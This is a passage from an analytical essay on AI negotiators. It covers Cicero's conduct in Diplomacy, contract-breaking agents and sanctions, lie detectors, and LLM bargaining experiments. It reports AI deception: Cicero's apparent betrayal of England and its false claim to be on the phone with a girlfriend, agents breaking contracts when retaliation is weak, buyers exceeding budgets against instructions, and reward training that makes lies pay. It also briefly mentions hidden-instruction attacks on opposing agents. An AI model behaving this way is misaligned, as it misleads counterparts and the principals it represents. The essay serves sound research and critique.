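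A third filter estimated how each draft would change the recipient's move and how that would affect Cicero's expected score. In sensitive positions, Cicero wrote eight drafts and discarded the three with the worst expected results. The filter's main purpose was to withhold information that would give away an attack. But a system that selects its words by their effect on the listener's behaviour could also be used for manipulation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research before anyone uses such methods outside games.

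### What "honest" meant

Cicero's design was honest in a narrow sense, because when it wrote to a player, the message-writing model received the order that Cicero actually planned to give that turn. Cicero had no step that replaced this order with a decoy, such as a friendly move while the planner prepared an attack, although supplying one would have been easy. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real order maximised Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate, at the risk of leaking its plans.

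This covered only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. In another exchange that Meta published, set in the game year 1901, Italy says it will need Cicero's help the following year, and Cicero replies that it is happy to give it. The planner had not chosen any orders for the following year, so the reply was based on a guess about what a person in Cicero's position would go on to do, and Cicero was free to do something else later. Intents also contained only orders, so the planner did not control the reasons Cicero gave or what it said about its feelings.

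A statement about the current turn could also become false. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when the turn ended. Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells England that the French fleet will leave the Channel, and this is its plan at the time. Two minutes later, Germany offers to help with an attack on England. Cicero recalculates, calculates a higher value for the attack, and orders it. The message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but England relied on a false statement when it gave its orders.

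Cicero was not built to stand by what it had said when its plan changed, or to write again, as a person might. The part of the program that decided when to write used the conversation and the board but not the current plan, so a change of plan did not prompt a correction. Short time limits made the problem slightly worse. To keep up, the team ran each conversation on a separate machine, and messages from other players did not interrupt it, so a message could be based on a plan that was already a little out of date.

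Whether this amounts to deception depends on what the game records show. But even if a system always states its current plan truthfully, that is much less useful to the other side than a promise. If Eastbrook's clerk knew that Millford's system did this, she would still have little idea what it would do on Friday, because its plan could change.

### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It faced 82 different people and averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. Cicero's average was more than double theirs, but this comparison makes its lead sound more dramatic than it was, because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100 per cent and a higher score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. An equal share would be 14.3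 per cent, and Cicero earned 1.8 times that.

Cicero finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. In the scores that Brown and colleagues list, three of the 45 people who played more than one game had a higher average than Cicero, and one of them averaged 35 per cent over 11 games.

It is harder to say how much of this came from negotiating. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before anyone spoke that turn. They counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Conversation raised Cicero's count from 2.1 to 2.6 a game, but the human players' count was 3.5. Talking therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but much of its advantage probably came from tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studied two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and also distinguishes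 Cicero's excellent strategy from its ability to communicate.

Simulated games gave a misleading picture of how much Cicero gained by negotiating. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero had an average score of 32 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent when it stayed silent. The score did not fall when the team stopped basing Cicero's messages on intents, and it rose to 50 per cent when Cicero sent about four times as many messages. The imitators treated frequent friendly messages as a sign of friendship, almost regardless of what the messages said. Sending more messages made little difference against copies of Cicero, which also considered whether a move was in the other player's interest. Anyone who tests an AI negotiator only against simulated people could easily be misled in the same way.

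### What the opponents knew

No opponent wrote during a game that they suspected Cicero was a program. One mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but the suspicion went no further. The short turns probably made Cicero's contradictions less suspicious, since people in a hurry also contradict themselves.

The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included AI players, but it did not tell the people in these 40 games that one of their opponents was a program. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that they expected players who knew to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without conversation, several players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it.

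After the experiments, the team told all the participants that they had played with a program, asked for their consent to publish the exchanges, and offered them ways to contact the researchers. Players could refuse publication, but they had no chance beforehand to refuse to play against the program. That may be a small wrong in a board game, but it would be a serious one in talks about a town's water supply. Brown and colleagues mention laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings.

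Cicero's opponents weren't told it was an AI, so its scores in the 40 games don't show how well it would have done against people who knew. An official dealing with an AI negotiator will often know what it is, and may be warier of it or feel less guilty about cheating it.

### Contracts, betrayal and sanctions

Cicero's opponents could punish a broken promise, but its planner barely took this into account. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied what happens when programs do expect punishment. Their programs played Diplomacy only against each other and, instead of conversing, made formal contracts that limited what two players could do in the next turn.

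The experiments tested two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, two players agreed not to attack each other. The other kind fixed every order that both players would give. To choose among contracts of this second kind, the programs simulated the likely results and looked for the largest product of the two players' gains, as in Nash's rule. When contracts were binding, programs that could make the second kind won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not make contracts. Programs that could make peace contracts won up to 56 per cent more often.

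The researchers then allowed programs to break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" signed a contract and then chose its moves as if it hadn't. A "Conditional Deviator" chose its best move assuming its partner would keep the contract. Kramár and colleagues wrote these rules, so the programs did not learn to break contracts on their own. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

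One defence was to refuse all further contracts with anyone who had broken one. This reduced the advantage of cheating, but retaliation worked better. After a breach, "Sanctioning Agents" stopped maximising their own chance of winning and maximised

own chance − α × the deviator's chance

with α set to 1. Suppose a Sanctioning Agent has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it leaves the deviator alone, and the deviator has 25. If it attacks, the figures fall to 17 and 12. The difference goes from −5 to +5, so it attacks, even though this costs it 3 points of its own chance. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

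Finally, the researchers built a "Learned Deviator", a program that learned when to break its contracts. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned both thresholds over many games against six Sanctioning Agents. The most successful version honoured 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and 99.7 per cent of the more detailed kind, and won only 1.7 and 1.0 per cent more often than the Sanctioning Agents, respectively.

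Those figures support the idea that a credible threat of punishment can keep a selfish negotiator mostly honest, but they don't show that relying on such a negotiator is safe. In games where the Learned Deviator broke a peace contract, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101, and it won 53 per cent of those games. It had presumably waited until it was already in a strong position. A state would have a similar record if it kept 99.8 per cent of its agreements but broke the one that protected its neighbour's border.

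Retaliation also harms the player who carries it out, so each player would rather leave it to the others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was not completely stable for this reason, and suggested that repeated games or a system of reputations might help. Their contracts also made a breach easy to recognise, because an order was either on the permitted list or not. By contrast, when Cicero told Italy that it would be happy to help the following year, Italy had to decide for itself what would count as help.

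## What the game records show about deception by Cicero

Meta released transcripts of Cicero's games, so outsiders could compare what it told people with what it then did. Bakhtin and colleagues had described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the Meta team, went further, tweeting that the team had designed Cicero never to backstab intentionally, but that "sometimes it changes its mind" (quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*).

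The team had a practical reason to want Cicero to be honest. Posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, it explained that the best Diplomacy players rarely lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built. Noam Brown, a team member, says in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the team filtered out the most extreme deception, but that Cicero would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

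Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023). They accused it of planning deception, breaking agreements once they stopped being useful, and lying about being human. The last charge concerns a game in which Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When another player asked where it had been, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

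Meta replied in May 2024, when the journal *Patterns* published the paper. According to the AFP report in Briefly's *AI systems are already deceiving us*, Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions. Meta said that Cicero was purely a research project, that it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in products. This reply doesn't settle whether Cicero lied or changed its mind.

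### One turn, message by message

The most serious charge concerns a single turn in which Cicero, playing France, dealt with the human players of England and Germany. England had a fleet in the North Sea. The steps below follow Park and colleagues' 2024 account, with some details of the messages from the essay *We need to talk about Cicero*.

1. Cicero and Germany agree on a "Sealion", a joint attack on England. Cicero asks Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea.
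2. Cicero tells England that it will support a move from the North Sea to Belgium, and England believes it.
3. Cicero tells Germany to go into the North Sea, and remarks that England thinks it has France's support.
4. The turn ends, and France attacks England in Belgium.

The 2023 version of the paper instead described the second step as a promise to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. The later account is more useful because it includes the order Cicero finally gave. In both versions, Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed plans, because it made friends with England only after it had agreed with Germany to attack.

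That is strong evidence, but the transcripts record messages and orders, not what Cicero was planning when it wrote each message. Its design leaves at least three explanations open:

- The plan changed twice, from attacking England to supporting it and back again, as Cicero recalculated after each message.
- The offer contradicted the plan. When experts checked Cicero's unfiltered drafts in 126 situations, about 7 per cent were inconsistent with its planned orders, and the filter did not catch every such message.
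- Cicero did plan to support England when it made the offer, because a fleet that leaves for Belgium opens the North Sea to Germany. It was then truthful about its order and silent about its purpose, and later found that attacking Belgium was better still.

*We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that the first explanation is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. The plans that Cicero calculated during those minutes would show which explanation is right. Researchers can record such plans, as they did in the later games described below.

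Cicero could have exploited England's mistake without any component designed to deceive. To predict England's move, it used the conversation that England had seen, which did not include the plot with Germany. If England's replies suggested a move to Belgium, Cicero would have expected that move and looked for the order that did best against it. It could then have chosen an attack that relied on England's false belief because that attack had the highest expected score.

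### Three definitions of deception

Whether Cicero deceived England depends partly on the definition of deception. The traditional definition requires an intent to mislead. Park and colleagues require only that a system systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under a third definition, any promise the speaker doesn't carry out counts as deception.

The table shows how these definitions apply to three of the cases Park and colleagues describe. In the second case, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to.

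| Case | Speaker's intent | False beliefs that serve an outcome | Promise against move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to support England, then attacked | Unproven | Deception | Deception |
| Agreed not to attack Russia, then attacked | Unproven | Probably deception | Deception |
| Claimed to be on the phone with a girlfriend | Unlikely | Doubtful | Does not apply |

Under the first definition, we can't say firmly whether Cicero deceived England, because nobody has published what Cicero planned when it made the promise. It is also philosophically unclear whether Cicero had deceptive intent. *The evolution of deception* distinguishes agents that have such intent from agents that learn a deceptive policy and apply it mindlessly. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes Cicero as having learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent.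 That description understates Cicero's abilities, since it predicted how each message would affect other players' moves. But a system can predict that England will go to Belgium without wanting England to believe something false.

Park and colleagues reply that many philosophers identify beliefs and goals by the role they play in behaviour, so a machine could have them. Their definition of deception doesn't rely on this argument, but it requires the behaviour to be "systematic", a term they admit in the 2024 version is subjective. They give examples of deception but no rate, and one exchange cannot establish a pattern. Cicero's design is a better argument that its behaviour was systematic, because it always pursued a higher score and never had to tell other players when it dropped a plan they were relying on.

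When Russia asked why Austria had attacked, Cicero, playing Austria, answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This explanation is poor evidence for or against deception, because Cicero's planner did not control the reasons Cicero gave.

The same applies to Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. More likely, the language model produced the kind of message people write when they come back late to a game. Cicero's opponents falsely believed that they were playing only with people, but by the second definition, Meta deceived them as much as Cicero did.

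The third definition is the easiest to apply because it requires only the messages and the orders. But it counts honest mistakes and justified changes of plan as deception, and it misses any deception that doesn't involve a promised move.

### Two dozen games with people who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* used the third definition to measure how often Cicero and people broke their word. The study covered 24 games, in which people took 69 seats, two to four per game, and copies of Cicero took the other 99. Negotiation lasted ten minutes a turn, and the human players received at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the people in Meta's league games, they knew from the start that they would face a program.

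Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. They then marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. The researchers recorded Cicero's planned moves directly from the program.

To compare players' messages with their moves, the researchers turned sentences into orders using abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. "I will support you there" might become an order for England's fleet in Norway to support Germany's move to Sweden. They trained a parser on 8,878 annotated utterances from earlier games. Only 598 of these spelled out a complete action. About half had nothing to do with moves, and most of the rest left out details that players could infer from the board, such as which unit would move.

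The program then counted two things:

- A broken commitment: a player says they will make a move, or agrees to make it, and the move is not among their final orders.
- A successful persuasion: one player suggests a move that was not in the other's original plan, and the other then makes it.

Persuasion in this sense doesn't prove that the message caused the change, since the player could have thought of the same move on their own during those ten minutes.

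| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments, as a share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8 per cent of their messages, but people succeeded about twice as often when the listener was human. Cicero was also hard to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero struggles to be convincing or duplicitous and does not react much to what others tell it. Calling Cicero an "expert liar" therefore seems wrong, at least as a description of its skill.

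Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but this overstates its advantage because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. They would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. The average number of supply centres at the end of the game is a better comparison. Cicero averaged more than human players did when playing each of the seven countries, with the gap large for Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and tiny for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

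A separate experiment suggests that Cicero's advantage came from tactics. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three copies in each game could send messages and four could not. Copies that sent messages about moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, and the true effect could easily have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The experiment didn't test how much talking helps against people, but its results fit the modest gain from conversation in Meta's league games.

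### How far to trust the rates

The detector made many mistakes. When the researchers checked about 4,800 messages, only about half of those it had flagged as broken commitments really were (a precision of 0.51), and it had found 71 per cent of the broken commitments that existed (a recall of 0.71). It did better on persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. The comparison between people and Cicero would still hold if the detector erred equally on both, but one may write in a way that is harder to parse.

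The detector also looked back only to the previous message, so it could miss a promise that emerged from a long discussion. In one example, a person playing Italy lied when agreeing to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey. The detector missed this because neither player had named a move. It might have missed Cicero's agreement with Russia not to attack for the same reason.

Counting per message also favours Cicero because it sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with about 107 for people. Counted per seat, Cicero had about 1.3 flagged commitments a game and people had about 1.4, so by that measure Cicero was hardly more reliable than the people it played. Neither rate reflects how much a promise mattered, so a player could keep dozens of small promises, break only the one that decided the game, and still have a low rate.

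People also reported lying to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to other people as lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports these as 3.7 and 0.6 per cent of all the messages that people sent, which makes the rate for Cicero look about six times as high. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, they are 5.3 and 2.0 per cent, so the rate for Cicero was between two and three times as high.

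USC Viterbi describes this as people lying to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI. Players did become good at recognising it, and their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end, where 1 is perfect. The published rates are consistent with that description but don't confirm it, because they compare lies to Cicero with lies to other people, not lies before and after a player recognised Cicero. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. But the detector did not find that people broke commitments to Cicero more often than to each other. Perhaps many of their lies concerned alliances or third parties, which the detector could not recognise.

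The players' suspicions were also unreliable. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 7.1 per cent of those from other people. Suspicions about messages between people can be checked against the sender's own label. Players suspected 162 of these messages and were right about five.

### Detecting an offer that is too good to be true

Several of the same researchers later tried to help players notice dangerous offers before acting on them. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that estimates what the receiver would lose if an offer were false. It extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses Cicero's model of expected scores to compare what would happen if each side kept or broke the deal.

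France's offer to England can illustrate the calculation, with invented scores. Suppose England expects 0.22 if it moves to Belgium with French support, 0.18 if it stays in the North Sea while France gives the same order, and 0.10 if it moves and France attacks. France expects 0.31 if it attacks after England has moved, and 0.25 if it attacks while England stays put. The system calculates three values:

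- Bait is what England gains by accepting, if France is honest: 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04.
- Switch is what England loses if it accepts and France betrays it: 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12.
- Edge is what a treacherous France gains from England's acceptance: 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06.

A small neural network then combines these values with the message's wording to determine whether to flag it. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on part of an earlier collection of twelve games between people, in which players had labelled their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies.

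It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. In the one false alarm, Germany could have profited from breaking an offer it had made to Russia, but it kept its word. The three values measure the temptation to cheat, which a negotiator may resist.

Of the 61 lies that the system missed, 41, including false excuses and professions of loyalty, contained no proposal that it could extract. Correcting the extracted proposals by hand raised recall only to 0.300. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that they wanted to maximise recall, so that users would stop and think about suspicious offers. By that standard the result is disappointing. A player could trust the system's warnings, but the lack of a warning was almost no evidence that a message was honest, since 6 per cent of the messages it let through were lies, compared with 8 per cent of all messages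 in the test.

The researchers also asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to judge the messages directly. It caught 55 per cent of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged messages was a lie. Because the model is small, this result is weak evidence of how the best current LLMs would do.

On Meta's much larger collection of games, the new system flagged 1.4 per cent of messages. Reviewers compared those messages with the senders' final orders and judged 72.7 per cent of them deceptive. Nobody had labelled the lies in this collection beforehand, so the test could not measure what share of them the system caught. The reviewers were looking for broken promises, which are not always lies.

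Nobody has yet tested whether such warnings help people during a game. The method would be harder to use outside Diplomacy, because it needs a good estimate of what both sides gain from every combination of moves. Cicero's model provides this for Diplomacy. Eastbrook's clerk has no such estimate for water, and she doesn't know what Millford would gain by deceiving her.

### What a game that permits betrayal can show

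Everyone who plays Diplomacy knows that the others may lie about their moves, so Strudler's defence of bluffing applies well here. If Cicero did lie to England about Belgium, England had little to complain about. Accepting lies about moves doesn't so clearly mean accepting a program that claims to have a girlfriend.

The game also gives players unusual reasons to lie. Over a whole game, one player's gain is always another's loss, whereas Millford and Eastbrook can both gain from a sale. Cicero's league opponents couldn't see usernames during play, which made it hard to carry a reputation from one game to the next. Neighbouring towns or states have much more to lose from being caught lying.

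On the other hand, Diplomacy players discover a broken promise within minutes, when everyone's orders appear on the board. Eastbrook might need years to discover that Millford's new aquifer didn't exist. A negotiator that rarely lies when exposure is quick and certain may lie more often when exposure is slow and uncertain. The rates from these games therefore can't be used to predict how often an AI negotiator would deceive people in real talks, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

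Cicero's failure to report changes of plan could carry over more easily, because it doesn't depend on the rules of the game. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares it to a case where two people agree to share a flat and one of them then gets a job in another town. If he says nothing for weeks, the other loses time he could have spent looking for somebody else, and it hardly matters that the first was sincere when he agreed. Eastbrook could reasonably insist that Millford's system give notice of any change of plan before the clerk opens the sluices.

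## Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained bots to divide books, hats and balls between them, and the bots learned to feign interest in items they did not value so they could concede them later. Millford's system would do the same if it pretended to care about the winter level.

LLMs can haggle without any such training, and researchers have since run more than 200,000 negotiations between them. The researchers usually write a role, a goal and a limit into each agent's instructions, let two agents exchange messages, and compare the result with both limits. Nearly all of these experiments involve a sale or a contract between two sides, while talks among several parties appear mostly in simulated diplomacy.

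### Warm and ruthless instructions

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, an open competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, received feedback from a preliminary round over the price of a table, and then had five days to prepare for the final. In the final, each agent met every other agent repeatedly, bargaining over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Both contracts covered several issues, so the two sides could gain by giving way on one issue in return for another. In all, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

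GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). The same instructions could score highly on both.

Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, agents with warmer instructions claimed more for themselves and left the other side more satisfied, because they reached more deals. Among the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations were more likely to end in deadlock.

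A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a friendly agent closes 90 per cent of its negotiations and takes 45 per cent of the surplus in each deal, while a tough agent closes 60 per cent and takes 60 per cent of the surplus. If the surplus is $200,000, the friendly agent averages $81,000 per negotiation and the tough one $72,000, even though the tough one gets more from each deal it closes.

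MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, regardless of fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport as a therapist would, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied. Its warmth was not a sign of good faith, since it used sympathy to gather information it could use against the other side.

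Some entrants also did well by subverting the opposing agent with hidden instructions, a weakness that human negotiators do not share.

Warmth may not have caused the better results in the competition, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The satisfaction ratings came from AI agents, not people. In a check against human ratings, the correlation was 0.576, so the AI ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones.

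### Broken budgets and disclosed limits

Reaching more deals helps only if the deals are worth having. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included negotiations in which the right result was no deal. Its agents haggled over real cars, houses and electronics. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 120 per cent of the retail price down to 80 per cent of the wholesale cost. If a laptop retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $800, the lowest budget is $640, so no price suits both sides.

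The researchers had nine models bargain over 50 products in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself. The researchers instructed buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers to reject any price below cost. All nine models sometimes broke these rules. The table gives the rates for five of them.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
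|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Negotiating a good price and staying within a budget seem to be separate skills. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, yet it exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini did. Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price, so the overspending affected the users with the least money.

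When users had plenty of money, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price because the budget allowed it, even though they had that information. In a sample of these conversations that the researchers read, the seller often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite instructions not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller then quoted a price close to that figure. If Millford's system behaved like this, it would pay close to the council's $500,000 limit for the water.

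Buyers with large budgets also settled sooner. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who cannot afford the retail price can only buy at a discount, but every buyer had instructions to get the lowest price it could.

To measure how much a weak agent costs its user, Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared deals between DeepSeek-R1 and weaker models with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Weaker buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect house sales and may not hold for a laptop.

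### Whether a more capable model gets more

Most of those models are now old, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the researchers tested it. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their game, a buyer knows how strong demand for a product is, the seller does not, and the two bargain over a quantity and a payment. The agents received the payoff formulas and the probabilities, so the experiment tested how well they bargain when someone has already set out the problem.

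Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs after every offer. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If the surplus shrinks with each round, as in Rubinstein's model, the delay destroys 21 to 34 per cent of it. Liang and Xu present this calculation as a stress test. Two programs can exchange three offers quickly, so the loss would be serious only if each round burdened the principals, as it would if the council had to meet before every reply.

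Capability mattered most for avoiding mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none.

It predicted less reliably who got the larger share. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer took an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models from different companies met, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's strongest model was a poor seller, keeping only 27 per cent of the surplus. Among models from the same company, the stronger one still had an advantage. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9 per cent and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2 per cent.

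The choice of supplier could therefore settle part of a dispute before anyone has made an argument. A shift of 7 to 18 percentage points in how Millford and Eastbrook split their $200,000 surplus is worth $14,000 to $36,000, and neither council is likely to know which way its software is biased.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached the simpler conclusion that more capable agents get better deals, and Anthropic's Project Deal found the same with real goods. The results are compatible if a large gap in capability outweighs a model's other tendencies and a small gap does not. The gap between GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is large, while the strongest models from three companies are much closer in capability.

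The findings of *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) are harder to reconcile with either study. It compared four LLMs with human negotiators and found that better models did not negotiate better. People adapted to the situation and worked out what the other side wanted. The LLMs made offers near the extremes of the zone of possible agreement and aimed for fixed points, whatever their bargaining power. A model could get better prices than its predecessor without adapting any better, so the studies may disagree partly because they define good negotiating differently.

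### Honesty when one side knows more

The words that agents exchange affect the price. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share when buying from a copy of itself rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. It therefore matters whether the words are true, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues set out to measure this.

The trials used ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The agents played Chatterjee and Samuelson's bargaining game for up to six rounds, sending a message with each offer. The buyer's price limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was worth making. In some trials both agents knew both limits, in some only one did, and in the rest each knew only its own.

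GPT-5.2 then read each conversation alongside the true limits and scored the honesty of the better-informed agent's claims about its own limit from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without lying. The table shows the scores when only one side knew both limits, along with the other side's share of the surplus.

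| Model, playing itself | Honesty of informed seller | Uninformed buyer's share | Honesty of informed buyer | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 70% | 1.02 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 69% | 1.01 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 66% | 1.16 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 59% | 1.26 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 58% | 1.23 | 64% |

All five models scored close to 1, which corresponds to paltering. In one conversation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered the goods at $1.95 and called this a fair price. Outright lies were rarer. In one, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller named a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

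Theory predicts that the side with more information will take most of the surplus, but the other columns show that the less informed side took most of it in every case, even though the informed agents misled their counterparts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agents' claims were not credible enough to move the price, while the less informed agents opened with extreme offers that drew the price towards them. They did not test this explanation separately.

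This result conflicts with *The Automated but Risky Game*, where a seller that learned the buyer's limit used it to raise the price. Here, a seller that knew the buyer's limit from the start got 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus. One difference is that the overpaying buyers in that paper disclosed their limits themselves and then accepted a price close to them, which a better model might not do. Another is that the evidence on disclosure comes from reading a sample of conversations, so it can't show how much the disclosure itself cost. Until someone tests this directly, Millford should assume that revealing its limit is risky.

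### How a reward for price can produce dishonesty

If misleading the other side gained the untrained agents nothing, they probably behaved that way because people haggle that way in the text that LLMs learn from. Training for profit adds another cause. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its share of the surplus. For a buyer with limit b, facing a seller with limit s, the reward for a deal at price p is

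(b − p) / (b − s)

and it is zero if there is no deal. If Millford's system were in training, a price of $420,000 would earn it 80/200 = 0.4, and a price of $380,000 would earn 0.6.

In each round of training, the model played the same scenario 16 times. The training program ranked the attempts by reward, then adjusted the model to make the text it wrote in the best attempts more likely and the text it wrote in the worst less likely. If Millford's system invents the aquifer under the football ground in one attempt and Eastbrook drops its price to $380,000, the adjustment makes that whole attempt more likely, including the sentence about the aquifer. A sound argument that lowered the price by the same amount would receive the same credit, because the formula includes the price but not how the agent obtained it.

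A model can come to lie without anyone wanting it to, as long as some lies work and carry no penalty. Similarly, almost nothing in the calculations of Cicero's planner penalised broken promises.

A penalty would change the calculation only if it were large enough. If a false claim saves Millford $40,000, the other side exposes it with probability q, and exposure costs the town c, then the lie pays whenever

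40,000 > q × c

With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, c would have to exceed $400,000, which is twice the whole surplus. In the training runs c was zero. Adding an honesty score to the reward would help only against lies the judge can recognise.

After training as a buyer, the model lowered the price by 45 per cent of the surplus when it knew both sides' price limits, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training as a seller raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method, and reduced honesty by up to 0.72. In the more extreme case, the average price was above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer was accepting deals at a loss, so the trained seller had learned to exploit the same weakness that causes agents to exceed their budgets.

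When one model was trained in both roles against itself, the two sides did not settle on an even split and made fewer deals than the untrained model. In some conditions, the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of the surplus. This resembles the case where both councils fix their delegates' orders, and each side's attempt to get more leaves less to share.

The fall in honesty is harder to interpret. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the trained model's messages stayed bland and that mainly its offers changed, moving past the other side's limit. The judge saw both the messages and the offers, so some of the drop in the honesty score may reflect harder bargaining rather than more false statements. The experiment also used only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The results support the argument about rewards, but they do not show how often a larger commercial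 model would start lying under the same training.

### Selecting emotions for their effect on price

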